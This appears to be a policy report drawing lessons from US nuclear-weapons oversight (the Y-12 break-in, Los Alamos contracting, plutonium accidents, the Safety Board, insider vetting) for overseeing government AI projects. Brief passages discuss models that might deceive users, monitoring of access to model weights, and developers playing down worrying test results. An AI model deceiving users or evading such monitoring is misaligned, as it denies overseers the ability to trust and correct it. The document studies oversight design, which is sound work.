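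Government investigators had warned of lax security at Y-12 at least two years before the break-in, according to a Washington Post report cited in POGO's *Extensive oversight of nuclear weapons facilities not such bad idea after all*. B&W and the federal site office both received a daily list of faulty equipment, but neither assessed the combined effect of the faults on any one part of the site. In May 2012, a separate DOE office judged that the systems at Y-12 were very likely to detect an intruder. That review covered only the alarms, which did go off on the night of the break-in.

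Sandia's safety record shows another weakness of self-assessment. Sandia managers had carried out 240 assessments of their own safety work since 2006, and only three found a problem serious enough to need a formal plan to correct it. The Inspector General reported that outside reviewers found numerous serious and recurring problems in roughly the same period. Sandia had not given its managers the tools or training to do the assessments well, so they were not necessarily hiding anything.

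Y-12's contractor had properly recorded its growing backlog of repairs. An operating contractor usually knows about a broken camera before anyone else, so the government should use its records. The failure at Y-12 was that nobody with authority over the contractor used them to demand repairs. In a government AI project, the equivalent of a broken camera might be a monitoring tool that has stopped logging who copies model weights. The contractor's engineers would probably notice first. A federal official needs to see their report, understand it and be able to stop access to the weights until the tool works.

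### Three operators at Los Alamos

The University of California ran Los Alamos for more than sixty years without having to compete for the contract. This was common. As of 2003, DOE had put only six of its 16 research laboratory contracts out to competition, according to GAO's *Contract Reform*.

The university lost its protected position over money and management. In 2002 Los Alamos fired two internal investigators who had publicly alleged widespread fraud, according to Physics Today's *LANL Contract to Open for Bid* (2003). In the Department of Energy's *DOE To Compete Los Alamos National Laboratory Management and Operations Contract* (2003), Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham held the university responsible for "systemic management failures" but praised its science. He let it finish its contract and invited it to compete for the next one. He also ordered that any new operator keep the existing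 staff and preserve their habit of scepticism and peer review.

To attract industrial bidders, DOE raised the fee from about $8 million a year to between $59 million and $79 million. The contract would last seven years and could be extended by up to 13 more for good performance, according to Government Executive's *Energy boosts contractor share at Los Alamos* (2005). The University of California joined with Bechtel and two other companies in a for-profit consortium, Los Alamos National Security, and beat a bid from the University of Texas and Lockheed Martin. Energy Secretary Samuel Bodman called it "a new contract with a new team" in the Los Angeles Times' *UC Retains Contract for Los Alamos*. The American Physical Society (APS 2006) reported that some Los Alamos staff thought critics had exaggerated the laboratory's problems and that DOE need not have reopened the contract.

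The consortium took over in June 2006. By 2012 it was having trouble earning the extra years.

| Fiscal year | Performance | Effect on the contract |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 68 per cent, against the 80 needed | NNSA waived the requirement and added a year |
| 2013 | Below the threshold | No added year |
| 2014 | $6.25 million of a possible $63.4 million fee | No added year, and NNSA took back one granted earlier |
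| 2015 | Above "satisfactory" in five of six categories | No added year, so the contract would end in 2017 |

POGO's *Nuclear Contractor's Award Fee Slashed by 90 Percent* describes the waiver. GAO also found that in the 2012 round an NNSA official gave two contractors extensions that their recommended scores did not justify, by raising one contractor's score and waiving the minimum for the other. Congress then required NNSA to report any future waivers.

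The 2014 fee cut followed an accident in which a drum of plutonium waste from Los Alamos burst in an underground store, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Los Alamos lab contractor loses $57 million over nuclear waste accident* (2015). The consortium improved in 2015 but scored 49 per cent for operations and infrastructure when it needed 51, according to Tabirian's *Los Alamos Lab Tripped Up by Another Hazardous Year* (2016). During 2015 an electrical explosion had critically injured a worker, and the laboratory had lost a certification for managing large projects after repeated failures.

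NNSA extended the contract while it chose a successor. In June 2018 it announced that Triad had won (NNSA 2018), and Triad took over that November. The new contract is worth an estimated $2.5 billion a year, according to the Texas A&M University System's *NNSA Awards Los Alamos National Laboratory Management & Operating Contract*. That figure covers the cost of running the laboratory and is not Triad's fee. The University of California has been part of all three operators, so a change of contractor at Los Alamos has mostly meant changing the university's partners and the senior managers.

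### What higher fees bought

DOE had tried paying contractors more before. In 1994 GAO reported that the University of California's compensation for running DOE laboratories had risen from $13 million to about $30 million a year, which DOE justified by saying that the university was accepting more financial risk. Yet DOE acknowledged that paying its for-profit contractors more to accept financial risk had been expensive and had not made them more accountable.

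The best later evidence comes from the National Research Council's *Managing for High-Quality Science and Engineering at the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2013). Its committee visited all three weapons laboratories after for-profit consortia had taken over the management of Los Alamos and Livermore. Annual fees had grown from under $10 million to about $60 million at Los Alamos, and to about $40 million at Livermore. With pension payments and a state tax the university had not had to pay, the new contracts took roughly $100 million a year from the laboratories' budgets.

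Some scientists feared that managers would put the fee ahead of research. The committee asked repeatedly for examples and received none. It also found that all three laboratories shared many of the worst management problems, including Sandia, which had kept the same contractor since 1993 for a fee of about $25 million. The comparison with Sandia suggests that the new contracts neither caused nor fixed those problems.

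Senior NNSA officials, seeking to reassure people worried about the science, told the committee that earning the fee was not a significant motive for the laboratories. If that was true, the government had little reason to expect a larger fee to improve security or safety.

The record at Los Alamos shows no measured improvement that the higher fee produced. The clearest security gain, a reduction in disks holding secret data, began under the university. The waste accident happened under the consortium, when more money depended on performance than ever before. That one accident does not prove that the new contract made Los Alamos more dangerous, because a laboratory's record can change for many reasons.

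Contractors' fees also depended only loosely on their performance. Consolidated Nuclear Security, the company that took over Y-12 after the break-in, scored 57 out of 100 for fiscal year 2015 but received $42.6 million of a possible $51.2 million, according to ExchangeMonitor's *CNS Takes Hit in NNSA Performance Evaluation* (2016). In late 2014 DOE's Inspector General found that Sandia's contractor had illegally used public money to lobby for an extension of its contract. NNSA still paid the contractor 93 per cent of its available award fee, POGO reported.

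Losing a contract is a much heavier penalty, and NNSA imposed it at Los Alamos over problems with safety, infrastructure and project management. But the new contractor, Triad, arrived more than five years after the failed evaluation of 2012, and most of the staff stayed. The case shows that the government can replace a contractor whose operations are poor, but it is weak evidence that the threat of replacement protects secrets.

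Yearly targets also have drawbacks. ExchangeMonitor reported that a panel advising NNSA in 2022, after about 250 interviews with senior staff, thought five or more years of secure funding was better for most purposes than pressing contractors to meet milestones every year. An AI contractor with a fee for finishing a training run on time would have a direct reason to put off repairing a monitoring tool or to play down a worrying test result. Losing a $60 million fee would hardly trouble a large AI company, and few other companies could take over its work. The power to halt a training run would therefore give the government a quicker and more credible sanction than withholding the fee or putting the contract out to competition.

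### On the high-risk list since 1990

In January 1990 GAO named 14 areas of government for special review because they were especially vulnerable to fraud, waste, abuse and mismanagement. One was DOE's management of its contracts, because the department had a history of supervising contractors inadequately. GAO uses the list to show Congress where to look, without imposing any penalty, and keeps an area on it until it is satisfied that the agency has fixed the underlying problem.

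A 2015 GAO audit shows part of the reason contract management stayed there. NNSA had told its field offices to rely on a contractor's self-assessment only if the contractor's system was good enough, but had not told them how to judge that. Five of the seven offices had written their own procedures, with different rating scales, and two had none. Headquarters had stopped reviewing the field offices' oversight because it thought the reviews were ineffective, and had not replaced them. It had also started and then abandoned a study of whether the offices had enough qualified staff. Three years after the break-in, NNSA agreed to GAO's recommendations on all of these problems.

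The laboratories' directors, among others, had long complained that federal oversight was too heavy. At a hearing on Y-12 reported by AIP, GAO's witness accepted that micromanagement wastes scarce resources but said that the problems GAO kept finding came from "ineffective oversight". DOE's Inspector General, Gregory Friedman, said his office had no evidence that burdensome oversight had caused the failures it investigated. Oversight can be both too heavy and ineffective, as when a field office demands approval for small purchases but fails to get a camera repaired.

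### Britain's return to public ownership

Britain, by contrast, ended private management of its Atomic Weapons Establishment, which designs, builds and maintains the country's nuclear warheads. A consortium of Lockheed Martin, Serco and Jacobs managed it until the Ministry of Defence took it back on 1 July 2021. Defence Secretary Ben Wallace had told Parliament in November 2020 that removing the commercial arrangements would let the ministry manage the nuclear deterrent with more agility and give taxpayers better value.

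The ministry kept the establishment as a government-owned company. Ministers no longer had a private consortium between them and the people running the site, and no longer had to pay a profit. But they also gave up the option of replacing one operator with another, so they now depend on choosing the right board and dismissing it if it fails. Wallace's reasons concerned control and cost, and do not suggest that the consortium had let secrets escape. The British change is therefore better evidence about who should direct a weapons laboratory than about how to guard one.

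### The lighter rules of August 2026

DOE governs its contractors through directives, which set requirements for areas such as safety, security and record-keeping. In August 2026 it issued new versions of some of them for its laboratories, plants and sites. *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026), the department's announcement, says that DOE reviewed selected directives on day-to-day work with help from laboratory leaders and updated requirements it considered outdated or duplicated. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said this would remove "unnecessary barriers" for scientists and technicians. The department promised to maintain rigorous safety and security standards, but the announcement did not list the requirements it had changed.

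DOE could cite more than three decades of outside reviews that had found its rules too complicated. A National Research Council committee reported that scientists and managers at the weapons laboratories were spending more and more time getting approval to work from home, take a laboratory computer off the site, buy office supplies or bring in a visitor without a clearance. The committee thought this came from declining trust between NNSA and the laboratories, and feared that people would avoid risks and do fewer experiments.

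The argument against lighter rules draws on DOE's decision in 2011 to cut or simplify many of its safety and security directives to reduce excessive oversight. Sanchez told the House Armed Services Committee that in April 2012 GAO found the benefits unclear, because DOE had never established whether the old directives were burdensome. The activists reached the uranium building three months after GAO's finding.

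The timing does not prove that the 2011 cuts contributed to the break-in, and nobody has shown that they removed a rule that would have stopped the intruders. Many of the guards' mistakes broke rules that were still in force. But the Inspector General thought that differences between DOE's requirements and NNSA's policy had probably contributed to the backlog of repairs. Someone trying to shorten a directive could mistake a 24-hour repair deadline for needless detail.

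DOE decided to work with laboratory leaders on the 2026 rewrite. As with self-assessment, the leaders know which rules waste time but also have an interest in having fewer rules. A sensible test for each requirement would be to ask what failure it prevents and who would notice if the contractor stopped meeting it. Requiring approval for office supplies would probably fail that test, while a repair deadline would pass, as would a clear statement that federal staff on the site can enforce the deadline.

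## Plutonium accidents and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board

Los Alamos had two serious nuclear safety failures in three years. The first began with a photograph, and the second, a waste drum accident, cost the laboratory's contractor most of its fee for 2014. The hazards were well known in both cases, and Congress had already created an independent overseer for such work, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB). The Board can inspect, advise and publish, but it cannot order work to stop.

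### Eight rods in a glovebox

On 11 August 2011 a technician in PF-4, the plutonium building at Los Alamos, placed eight plutonium rods side by side in a glovebox, a sealed container that workers reach into through built-in gloves. The technician wanted to photograph the rods for senior managers. The staff hoped the picture would win their bosses' praise, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *A near-disaster at a federal nuclear weapons laboratory takes a hidden toll* (2017).

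Plutonium constantly gives off neutrons. A neutron that hits another plutonium nucleus can split it, which releases energy and two or three more neutrons. In a small piece of metal on its own, most neutrons escape and the reaction stops. When several pieces are close together, neutrons leaving one piece enter the next.

Engineers describe this with a multiplication factor, k, which is the number of fissions in one generation divided by the number in the one before. If k is 0.9, a generation of 1,000 fissions leads to one of 900, then 810, and so on towards zero. At 1 the reaction sustains itself, and the plutonium is "critical". Above 1 it grows, usually within a fraction of a second. The burst of radiation can kill people nearby, though the metal does not explode like a bomb. The Center for Public Integrity counted at least 60 criticality accidents since the start of the nuclear age, with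 21 deaths.

A supervisor came back from lunch, saw the rods and told a technician to move them apart. Her order broke the safety rules. Hands and arms are mostly water, which reflects neutrons back into the metal, so reaching in could have set off the reaction she wanted to prevent. The safer response is to leave the room and let specialists decide how to separate the rods.

Nobody was hurt, and the laboratory made no public announcement. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Occurrence Report* (2011) classed the event as a management concern, but officials privately called it the most dangerous nuclear incident at the building in years. Nearly all the engineers responsible for preventing criticality accidents then left. According to the Center for Public Integrity, they were frustrated by sloppy work and by managers who they thought cared more about profit than safety.

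Recorded breaches of criticality rules numbered 16 in 2011, 15 in 2012 and 15 in the first half of 2013 alone, according to Board figures reproduced by the Los Alamos Study Group, a local watchdog. Better reporting can also raise such counts, but the Board's staff found other evidence of problems when they reviewed the programme that May. The Board told the Energy Secretary that the laboratory was breaking DOE requirements and industry standards (DNFSB, 2013). Some of the faults were old, which the Board took as a sign that federal oversight and the contractor's self-assessment were not working.

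The laboratory first paused work in one room, where the Board's staff had found nuclear material in a workstation. Neile Miller, the acting head of NNSA, then called the laboratory's director, Charles McMillan, and recommended shutting down plutonium operations at once, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Safety problems at a Los Alamos laboratory delay U.S. nuclear warhead testing*. McMillan paused all work with fissile material in PF-4 on 27 June 2013, almost two years after the photograph.

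Managers expected a short pause, but had trouble meeting basic safety standards. The Department of Energy's own assessors were still examining the restart in January 2016, according to its *Review of the Plutonium Facility Restart of Fissile Material Operations* (2016). For roughly four years, the facility stopped making new warhead cores and cutting into ageing ones to check that the stockpile would still function. No other American site could do either kind of work.

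### A drum packed with the wrong litter

The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP), in the salt beds of south-eastern New Mexico, is the government's only underground repository for nuclear waste. Los Alamos was repackaging nitrate salt waste that it had first packaged between 1979 and 2007, so that it could be shipped to WIPP. Workers added organic cat litter to soak up the liquid.

Nitrates supply oxygen, and litter made from plant matter is fuel. The mixture can heat up by itself, and in a closed drum it produces heat faster than the heat can escape. A mineral litter would not have burned. Los Alamos packed the drum in December 2013, and on 14 February 2014 the reaction forced it open underground.

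Nobody was underground at the time. Tests later found low levels of internal contamination in 21 people, and instruments detected traces of plutonium and americium outside the site, according to the Department of Energy's *Radiological Release Event at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP)* (2015).

Department of Energy (DOE) investigators worked in two stages because they could not reach the drum at first. Their first report, *Radiological Release Event at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (2014), covered how the radiation escaped. They found that the ventilation system had design faults, safety programmes had decayed, and staff were slow to recognise the release. They identified the root cause as a failure by managers, both at the company running the plant and at DOE's local office, to understand and control the hazard.

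The second stage, a year later, examined why the drum burst. According to *Report faults management at Los Alamos and DOE for nuclear waste accident* (Kramer, 2015), the investigators called the accident preventable and put most of the blame on Los Alamos. They also faulted DOE headquarters, NNSA and WIPP's operator.

WIPP reopened in January 2017, almost three years after the accident, and waste from other sites piled up in the meantime. The Los Angeles Times estimated in 2016 that the long-term cost could exceed $2 billion. The accident involved one drum, but it cost far more than the contractor lost in fees, and the government paid most of it.

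### How the Safety Board works

During the Cold War, officials put weapons production ahead of safety, and DOE supervised itself. The accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, along with revelations about DOE's plants, led Congress to doubt that self-supervision was enough. Congress created the Safety Board as an independent agency in 1988, according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025).

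The Board has five seats. The President nominates experts in nuclear safety, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can belong to the same party. Its staff of about 110 covers about 100 facilities at ten sites. Resident inspectors and other technical staff work at five of the sites, including Los Alamos and Y-12. The inspectors write weekly reports, which the Board has normally published. Engineers report monthly on the other five sites.

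The Board's strongest tool is a formal recommendation. The Board must publish the recommendation for public comment, and the Energy Secretary must answer in writing but may reject it. The Board can also require DOE to report on a problem by a set date. It issued 20 letters on safety issues in fiscal year 2024, and half included such a requirement. It cannot write rules or impose fines. *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Sosson, 2026) quotes the law's description of the Secretary as both "operator and regulator" of the facilities.

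The Board can raise dangers that nobody on site has considered. In January 2024 it recommended changes after finding that Los Alamos had not analysed what would happen if a truck carrying radioactive material went off one of the site's cliffs. It also questioned the design of a new plutonium plant at Savannah River, in South Carolina, which assumed that workers would see or smell a spill or fire and get out before receiving any radiation.

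### One recommendation, seven years on

In Recommendation 2019-2, the Board asked DOE to improve the safety of the Savannah River facilities that handle tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used in warheads. The Board feared that an accident, such as a fire after an earthquake, could expose people working near the buildings to large doses of radiation. DOE rejected the recommendation.

The Board then used its lesser power, and in October 2023 required a yearly report and briefing from DOE on upgrades to safety systems and further analysis of the risk. DOE did not deliver the report due on 4 April 2026 and gave no explanation, according to DNFSB (2026). DOE had agreed to do some work despite rejecting the recommendation, but by mid-2026 the Board could no longer tell Congress how far that work had got.

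Judging the Board by a single rejected recommendation is harsh. It had more influence at PF-4 in 2013, where its staff's findings led to the first pause and added to the evidence for the larger one. But the Board was not the only influence, since Miller had her own specialists and could see that the laboratory's engineers were leaving. In both cases the outcome depended on whether an official with authority over the work agreed with the Board.

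A glovebox fire at PF-4 in June 2026 was the fourth since 2023 that the Board considers preventable, and most of the building's gloveboxes lack the automatic fire suppression they are required to have, according to Horwath (2026), in *Federal safety board raises concerns about glove box fire at Los Alamos*.

### Who decides what the inspectors may see

The Board can advise DOE but can't give it orders, so it depends heavily on information. The law requires DOE to give the Board "prompt and unfettered" access to whatever the Board considers necessary. In 2018 DOE issued Order 140.1, which let the department decide what the Board needed and withhold drafts and internal deliberations.

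Congress responded in the defence act for fiscal year 2020 by allowing the Secretary to refuse access only if the person lacks the right clearance or does not need the information for their duties. It also confirmed that the Board may see deliberative documents if it keeps them confidential. GAO concluded that the order had wrongly put DOE in charge of the Board's access. DOE rewrote the order, and in 2022 DOE and the Board signed an agreement on how to work together.

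The settlement lasted until late 2025. DNFSB (2025) reported no refusals for the first half of that year. In March 2026, two senior DOE officials sent field managers a memo that revived much of the 2018 position. They told staff not to share draft standards, and to send headquarters any request that might exceed the Board's authority before answering it.

The officials argued that the Board is an advisory agency, and that the Secretary must protect confidential advice and keep control of operations. They also pointed out that the law excludes the safety of atomic weapons from the Board's functions. They said the law covers only defence nuclear facilities, and many buildings at these sites do not fall into that category.

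In reply, DNFSB (2026) pointed to the sentence after the weapons exclusion, which gives the Board access to any weapons information it needs for its other work. The Board reviews how workers take a warhead apart, though not the warhead's design. The Board has the stronger case on drafts and on who decides what is necessary, because Congress changed the law in 2020 to settle those questions. DOE's case is stronger on buildings outside the Board's remit.

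By July the Board had counted eight explicit refusals in six months and called its access problems the worst in its history. NNSA had shut its staff out of a regular call on safety at the sites and denied them schedules for underground plutonium experiments in Nevada. The Board also had to abandon a review of the electrical testers that workers use on warheads at the Pantex plant in Texas, where a stray current could be disastrous. The Nevada dispute was still unresolved in late November, according to Neugeboren (2026) in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*.

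### A board with one member

The Board needs three members for a quorum, and it has not had all five since 2017.

| Date | Members | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 to July 2024 | 2 | First loss of quorum |
| January 2025 | 2 | Chair's term ends; quorum lost again |
| October 2025 | 1 | Acting chair leaves; Patricia Lee remains |
| January 2026 | 1 | After a year without a quorum, power to issue formal recommendations lapses |
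| July 2026 | 1 | Board reports eight refusals of access and has stopped posting inspectors' reports |

Lee's term ends in October 2027, according to the American Nuclear Society's *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum*. The technical staff still carry out inspections, and the last acting chair delegated the power to require reports from DOE to senior officials. But without a quorum, the Board cannot issue the formal recommendations that DOE must answer in public. Some DOE officials have also cited the lack of a quorum as a reason for not answering the Board's requests, although DOE's duty to cooperate does not depend on a quorum.

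An earlier reform is part of the cause. Reviews in 2018 found that quarrels among members had made the Board dysfunctional, and an index of staff satisfaction stood at about 39 out of 100. To get difficult members to leave, Congress barred all members from staying past their terms except to preserve a quorum. The index reached 70 in 2024. But nomination and confirmation can take more than a year, and each five-year term starts when the last one ends, even if the seat is empty. The newest member was sworn in almost two years into the term. A President can now weaken the Board by not nominating anyone. An AI oversight board would be harder to empty if members stayed until their successors arrived.

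The Board also lost much of its audience when it stopped posting its inspectors' reports. According to Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*, it did so while it and DOE reviewed how to handle sensitive documents. An overseer of a secret AI project could lose its audience even more easily, since officials could classify almost anything it wrote. It would need a guaranteed way to send its full reports to members of Congress with clearances.

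The Board's staff have still been useful. When government funding lapsed in fiscal year 2026, NNSA sent most of its federal employees home while its contractors carried on with nuclear work. DNFSB (2026) told the Energy Secretary that the Board's oversight had continued throughout.

The Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026) links the Board's decline to a wider push for faster weapons production, including the lighter rules of August 2026, which DOE calls Project Velocity. DOE revised 46 directives and cancelled four as part of that project. A letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) asks DOE's inspector general to investigate whether contractors influenced the changes and whether DOE had any safety analysis to justify them. The Board might have answered some of those questions earlier, but DOE had refused to give it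 drafts of the changes.

### Advice or orders

The usual alternative to an adviser is a regulator such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial reactors and can shut them down. PF-4 illustrates the case for giving an overseer that power. Only people responsible for producing plutonium parts could halt the work there, and they took almost two years to do so. DOE could also reject the tritium recommendation without persuading anyone outside the department.

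DOE argues for an adviser rather than a regulator because the Secretary is responsible for both safety and the nuclear deterrent, and so should make the final decision. The pause at PF-4 gives this argument some support, because it also stopped checks on the condition of the stockpile. A body responsible only for safety might give too little weight to such effects on the deterrent. An operator who needs a regulator's permission may also come to treat the permit as proof that the work is safe. And an adviser can raise a danger that breaks no rule, such as a truck going off a cliff, while a regulator usually needs a rule or a licence as the basis for an order.

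Legal power does not protect a regulator from politics either. Under an executive order, the NRC is revising 47 regulations and proposes to remove the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", according to a September 2026 letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026). The Board had asked for a DOE memo about dropping the same principle and never received it. But the NRC had to publish its proposal, so senators could question it before it took effect. A regulator whose rules are public has this advantage whether or not it can shut a plant.

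For an AI project, the choice also depends on what an inspector can measure. Criticality engineers can calculate k from the mass, shape and spacing of the plutonium and whatever surrounds it. They set limits well below the danger point and post them at the glovebox. An inspector who finds eight rods where the limit allows fewer has grounds to stop the work, and the operator has little basis for disputing the finding.

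Nobody can calculate in the same way whether a model will deceive its users or help someone make a weapon. Researchers can test it, but their tests cover only a sample of the situations in which it will be used, and a good result does not show how close the model is to behaving badly. An overseer who halted a training run over a worrying result would have to defend a judgement, and the developers, who know the model better, could often give a plausible reply.

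Other parts of an AI project are easier to check. An inspector can check whether the log of access to the weights is running, whether the agreed tests took place before a model went into use, and whether anyone altered the results. An overseer could reasonably have the power to halt work over breaches like these. What a model might do is harder to judge, so there the overseer would have to rely more on advice. It would have a right to see the evidence, and a named official would have to answer its advice in writing. An official who overrules the overseer should also have to give Congress reasons before the work continues, which the Energy Secretary did not have to do over the tritium buildings.

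## Vetting and monitoring people with access

An inspector can check that access to model weights is logged, but somebody first has to decide who may have access. DOE had more than 13,000 federal employees and over 120,000 contractor employees in 2022, according to GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2023). Anyone among them with authorised access to DOE's buildings or networks is an insider. Most insiders go through only some of DOE's checks, but those in the most dangerous jobs go through nearly all.

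### From application to clearance

An applicant for a Q clearance fills in a long questionnaire about past addresses, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and arrests. Investigators compare the answers with official records and interview people who know the applicant. A DOE security specialist then judges the results against government-wide guidelines.

The government used to repeat the investigation every few years. Under a reform called Trusted Workforce 2.0, it is moving to continuous vetting, which means automated checks of criminal, financial and other records for as long as a person holds a clearance. If a check turns up something serious, DOE can suspend the clearance while it investigates. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) count both the guidelines and continuous vetting among the government's established defences against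 insiders.

With continuous vetting, officials learn of an arrest or an unpaid debt much sooner. But it does little to detect a private change of mind like Theodore Hall's, which may leave no record.

### The Human Reliability Program

DOE keeps its closest watch on people who work with nuclear weapons or with Category I quantities of plutonium or enriched uranium, the quantities that need the most protection. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Human Reliability Program*, which sets the rules, also covers people who know the weak points in the protection of nuclear shipments. DOE can add other jobs whose holders could seriously harm national security. Before nominating a job for the program, a manager must check whether a physical barrier or another control would make that unnecessary, and use that control if practicable.

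Members need a Q clearance and must pass four reviews every year. The supervisor looks for warning signs such as deceit, money trouble, unusual stress or uncontrolled anger. A doctor examines the member and a psychologist interviews them. Members also take a formal psychological test at entry and every third year. A manager weighs these results together with drug and alcohol tests, and a security specialist goes through the member's security file.

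Each member takes at least one random drug test and one random alcohol test a year, and must turn up within two hours of being notified. A member with a breath-alcohol reading of 0.02 per cent, a quarter of the usual American limit for driving, must go home for 24 hours. Nobody can join within five years of taking a hallucinogen. Members must report any condition for which they need medication or treatment, and any behaviour that suggests a colleague is unreliable.

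A supervisor who reasonably believes that a member is unreliable must take them off the work at once and bar them from entering the rooms that hold the material, even with an escort. The temporary removal alone is not a reason to cut the member's pay. If managers then conclude that the member no longer qualifies, the senior federal manager at the site decides whether to revoke the certification.

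The member has 20 working days to ask that manager to reconsider or to request a hearing before an administrative judge. At the hearing the member can bring a lawyer, call witnesses and cross-examine other witnesses. But the member must show that the decision was clearly wrong or that the circumstances are extraordinary, and the judge must resolve any doubt in favour of security. Evidence that the member has reformed since the decision does not count. Either side can appeal to a DOE under secretary, who makes the final decision.

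For an AI project, the most useful feature of this approach is that it separates removing someone from punishing them. A supervisor who can suspend an engineer's access to the weights for a week without ending their career will probably act sooner than DOE did with Wen Ho Lee. The medical checks fit less well, because an AI project mainly needs to worry about who can copy weights or switch off the logs, whereas a drunk technician can cause a disaster with a warhead in seconds. Requiring staff to report psychiatric treatment might also deter some of them from seeking it.

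The programme's legal basis has recently looked less secure. In May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) issued a rule that would have made the regulation expire after five years unless the Secretary extended it. DOE argued that an expiry date forces officials to review old rules, and it promised to invite public comment before letting any of them lapse. It withdrew the rule on 9 July after objections, but a companion proposal with the same aim could still go ahead, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026). DOE's security reforms have often faded when a Secretary left, so a safeguard that needs regular renewal could disappear through neglect.

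For some work, DOE does not rely on one person's reliability. Under DOE's two-person rule, the people responsible for an item such as a nuclear explosive must stay where they can clearly see each other or the item. The rule works only if the second person understands the task well enough to notice something wrong, and a colleague who approves every file transfer without reading the request adds very little protection.

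### Polygraphs when spies are rare

A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses during questioning, and an examiner uses them to infer whether the person is lying. After the Lee case, DOE began planning its first polygraph screening programme, for about 800 employees. Congress expanded it to 13,000 people in October 1999 and to roughly 20,000 the next year, according to Cumming's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2003).

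The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) based its accuracy estimates on 57 studies, all about specific incidents and most of them mock crimes. It concluded that a polygraph about a specific incident does much better than chance, but is far from perfect, when people aren't trained to beat it. Screening is harder because the examiner has to ask something vague, such as whether the person has ever revealed a secret. The report also warned that a trained spy might be able to control the responses. Its final chapter called the evidence overall "scanty and scientifically weak".

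Because spies are rare, even a good test for them performs badly. The committee imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and a polygraph more accurate than the research supports. Examiners can set a low failing threshold to catch most spies, or a high one to spare innocent people.

| Threshold | Spies who fail | Innocent people who fail | Spies who pass | Chance that a person who fails is a spy |
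|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | About 1 in 200 |
| High | 2 | 39 | 8 | About 1 in 20 |

The last column follows from Bayes' rule. If p is the share of spies among the staff, s the share of spies who fail and f the share of innocent people who fail, the chance that someone who fails is a spy is ps / (ps + (1 − p)f). At the low threshold, p is 0.001, s is 0.8 and f is 0.16, so the chance is about 1 in 200. If the 10,000 staff included one spy instead of ten, the same test would give a chance of about 1 in 2,000. Screening 20,000 staff this way would put about 3,200 innocent people under suspicion.

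Repeating the test helps less than it seems, because an innocent person who fails once out of nervousness will probably be nervous the next time too. Even if the errors on two tests were independent, about 256 innocent people would fail both, along with six of the ten spies. Doctors can follow a crude screening test with a more accurate one, but the committee pointed out that no such follow-up exists for the polygraph.

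The committee did think polygraphs probably deter some people and prompt others to confess, as long as employees believe the tests work. It advised DOE to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further. It worried that officials who trust the polygraph too much would relax other precautions.

Congress told DOE to revise its polygraph programme in light of these findings (Congressional Research Service, *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*, 2009), and DOE replaced its earlier rules (Department of Energy, 2006). People with the most sensitive access now have a counter-intelligence evaluation at least every five years. Under the current Code of Federal Regulations, DOE can add a polygraph if the evaluation suggests a hidden tie to a foreign power. It can also select staff for polygraphs at random, including system administrators on classified systems. An employee who refuses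 loses access to the protected information. This is much closer to what the committee advised, because DOE now polygraphs most people only when it has another reason for concern.

### Seven missing safeguards

In 2010 an Army intelligence analyst, Chelsea Manning, leaked a huge number of secret files. The President then ordered every agency with classified networks to set up an insider threat programme, and DOE created its own in 2014. The programme was supposed to bring together what security, counter-intelligence, personnel and computer staff each knew about the same person, which nobody had done in Lee's case.

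GAO examined the programme between December 2021 and May 2023. Its auditors interviewed officials and contractors at all eight nuclear weapons sites and compared DOE's practice with the government's 26 minimum standards. They also drew on four earlier reviews by outside bodies and DOE's own assessors. The programme still failed to meet seven of the standards more than eight years after it began.

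| Minimum standard | What reviewers found |
|---|---|
| Train all cleared staff when they start and every year | DOE's order did not require yearly training |
| Check that staff completed the training | Many contractors kept separate records, so DOE could not confirm it |
| Review whether the programme follows law and policy | DOE had no formal arrangement for independent reviews |
| Monitor users on all classified networks | DOE did not monitor some networks, and did not know how many stand-alone ones it had |
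| Set procedures for obtaining sensitive records | The order gave programme staff no procedure for requesting, for example, law enforcement files |
| Train programme staff in privacy and civil liberties law | Training was informal and varied by site |
| Report to the Secretary every year | DOE had submitted no report since the one for 2017 |

The unmonitored networks are the most worrying problem, since Lee copied files on a computer network. DOE told GAO that it could still respond to a problem on those networks if someone detected it by other means.

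GAO traced many of the problems to divided responsibility. The official in charge of the programme worked in the security office, while the counter-intelligence office ran the centre that analysed reports. The DOE Office of Inspector General (2023) found that groups at the sites did not consistently send the centre their information. Reviewers had made about 50 findings and recommendations since 2015, and DOE did not formally track what it had done about them. DOE was paying NASA for technical help, but NASA ended its review in 2021 because DOE had made so little progress on NASA's advice.

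By spring 2026 DOE had carried out five of GAO's seven recommendations. GAO rated the other two, on tracking reviewers' findings and on working out what money and staff the programme needs, as partly addressed. Most of the progress came from a new order in December 2024 that placed the analysis centre under the programme's senior official and spelled out what contractors must do. GAO closed four recommendations because of what the order requires, which is weaker evidence than a count of monitored networks would be.

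In 2017, DOE recorded about 250 insider incidents, about 100 of which it considered serious. Most were unintentional, such as sending secret information over an unclassified system. At least one was criminal, and the perpetrator went to prison for taking nearly $500,000 in bribes.

### Insiders in other organisations

In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), the nuclear security specialists Bunn and Sagan drew ten lessons, each from mistakes that organisations had made about their own people. They looked beyond nuclear sites to banks, armies, bodyguards and intelligence agencies.

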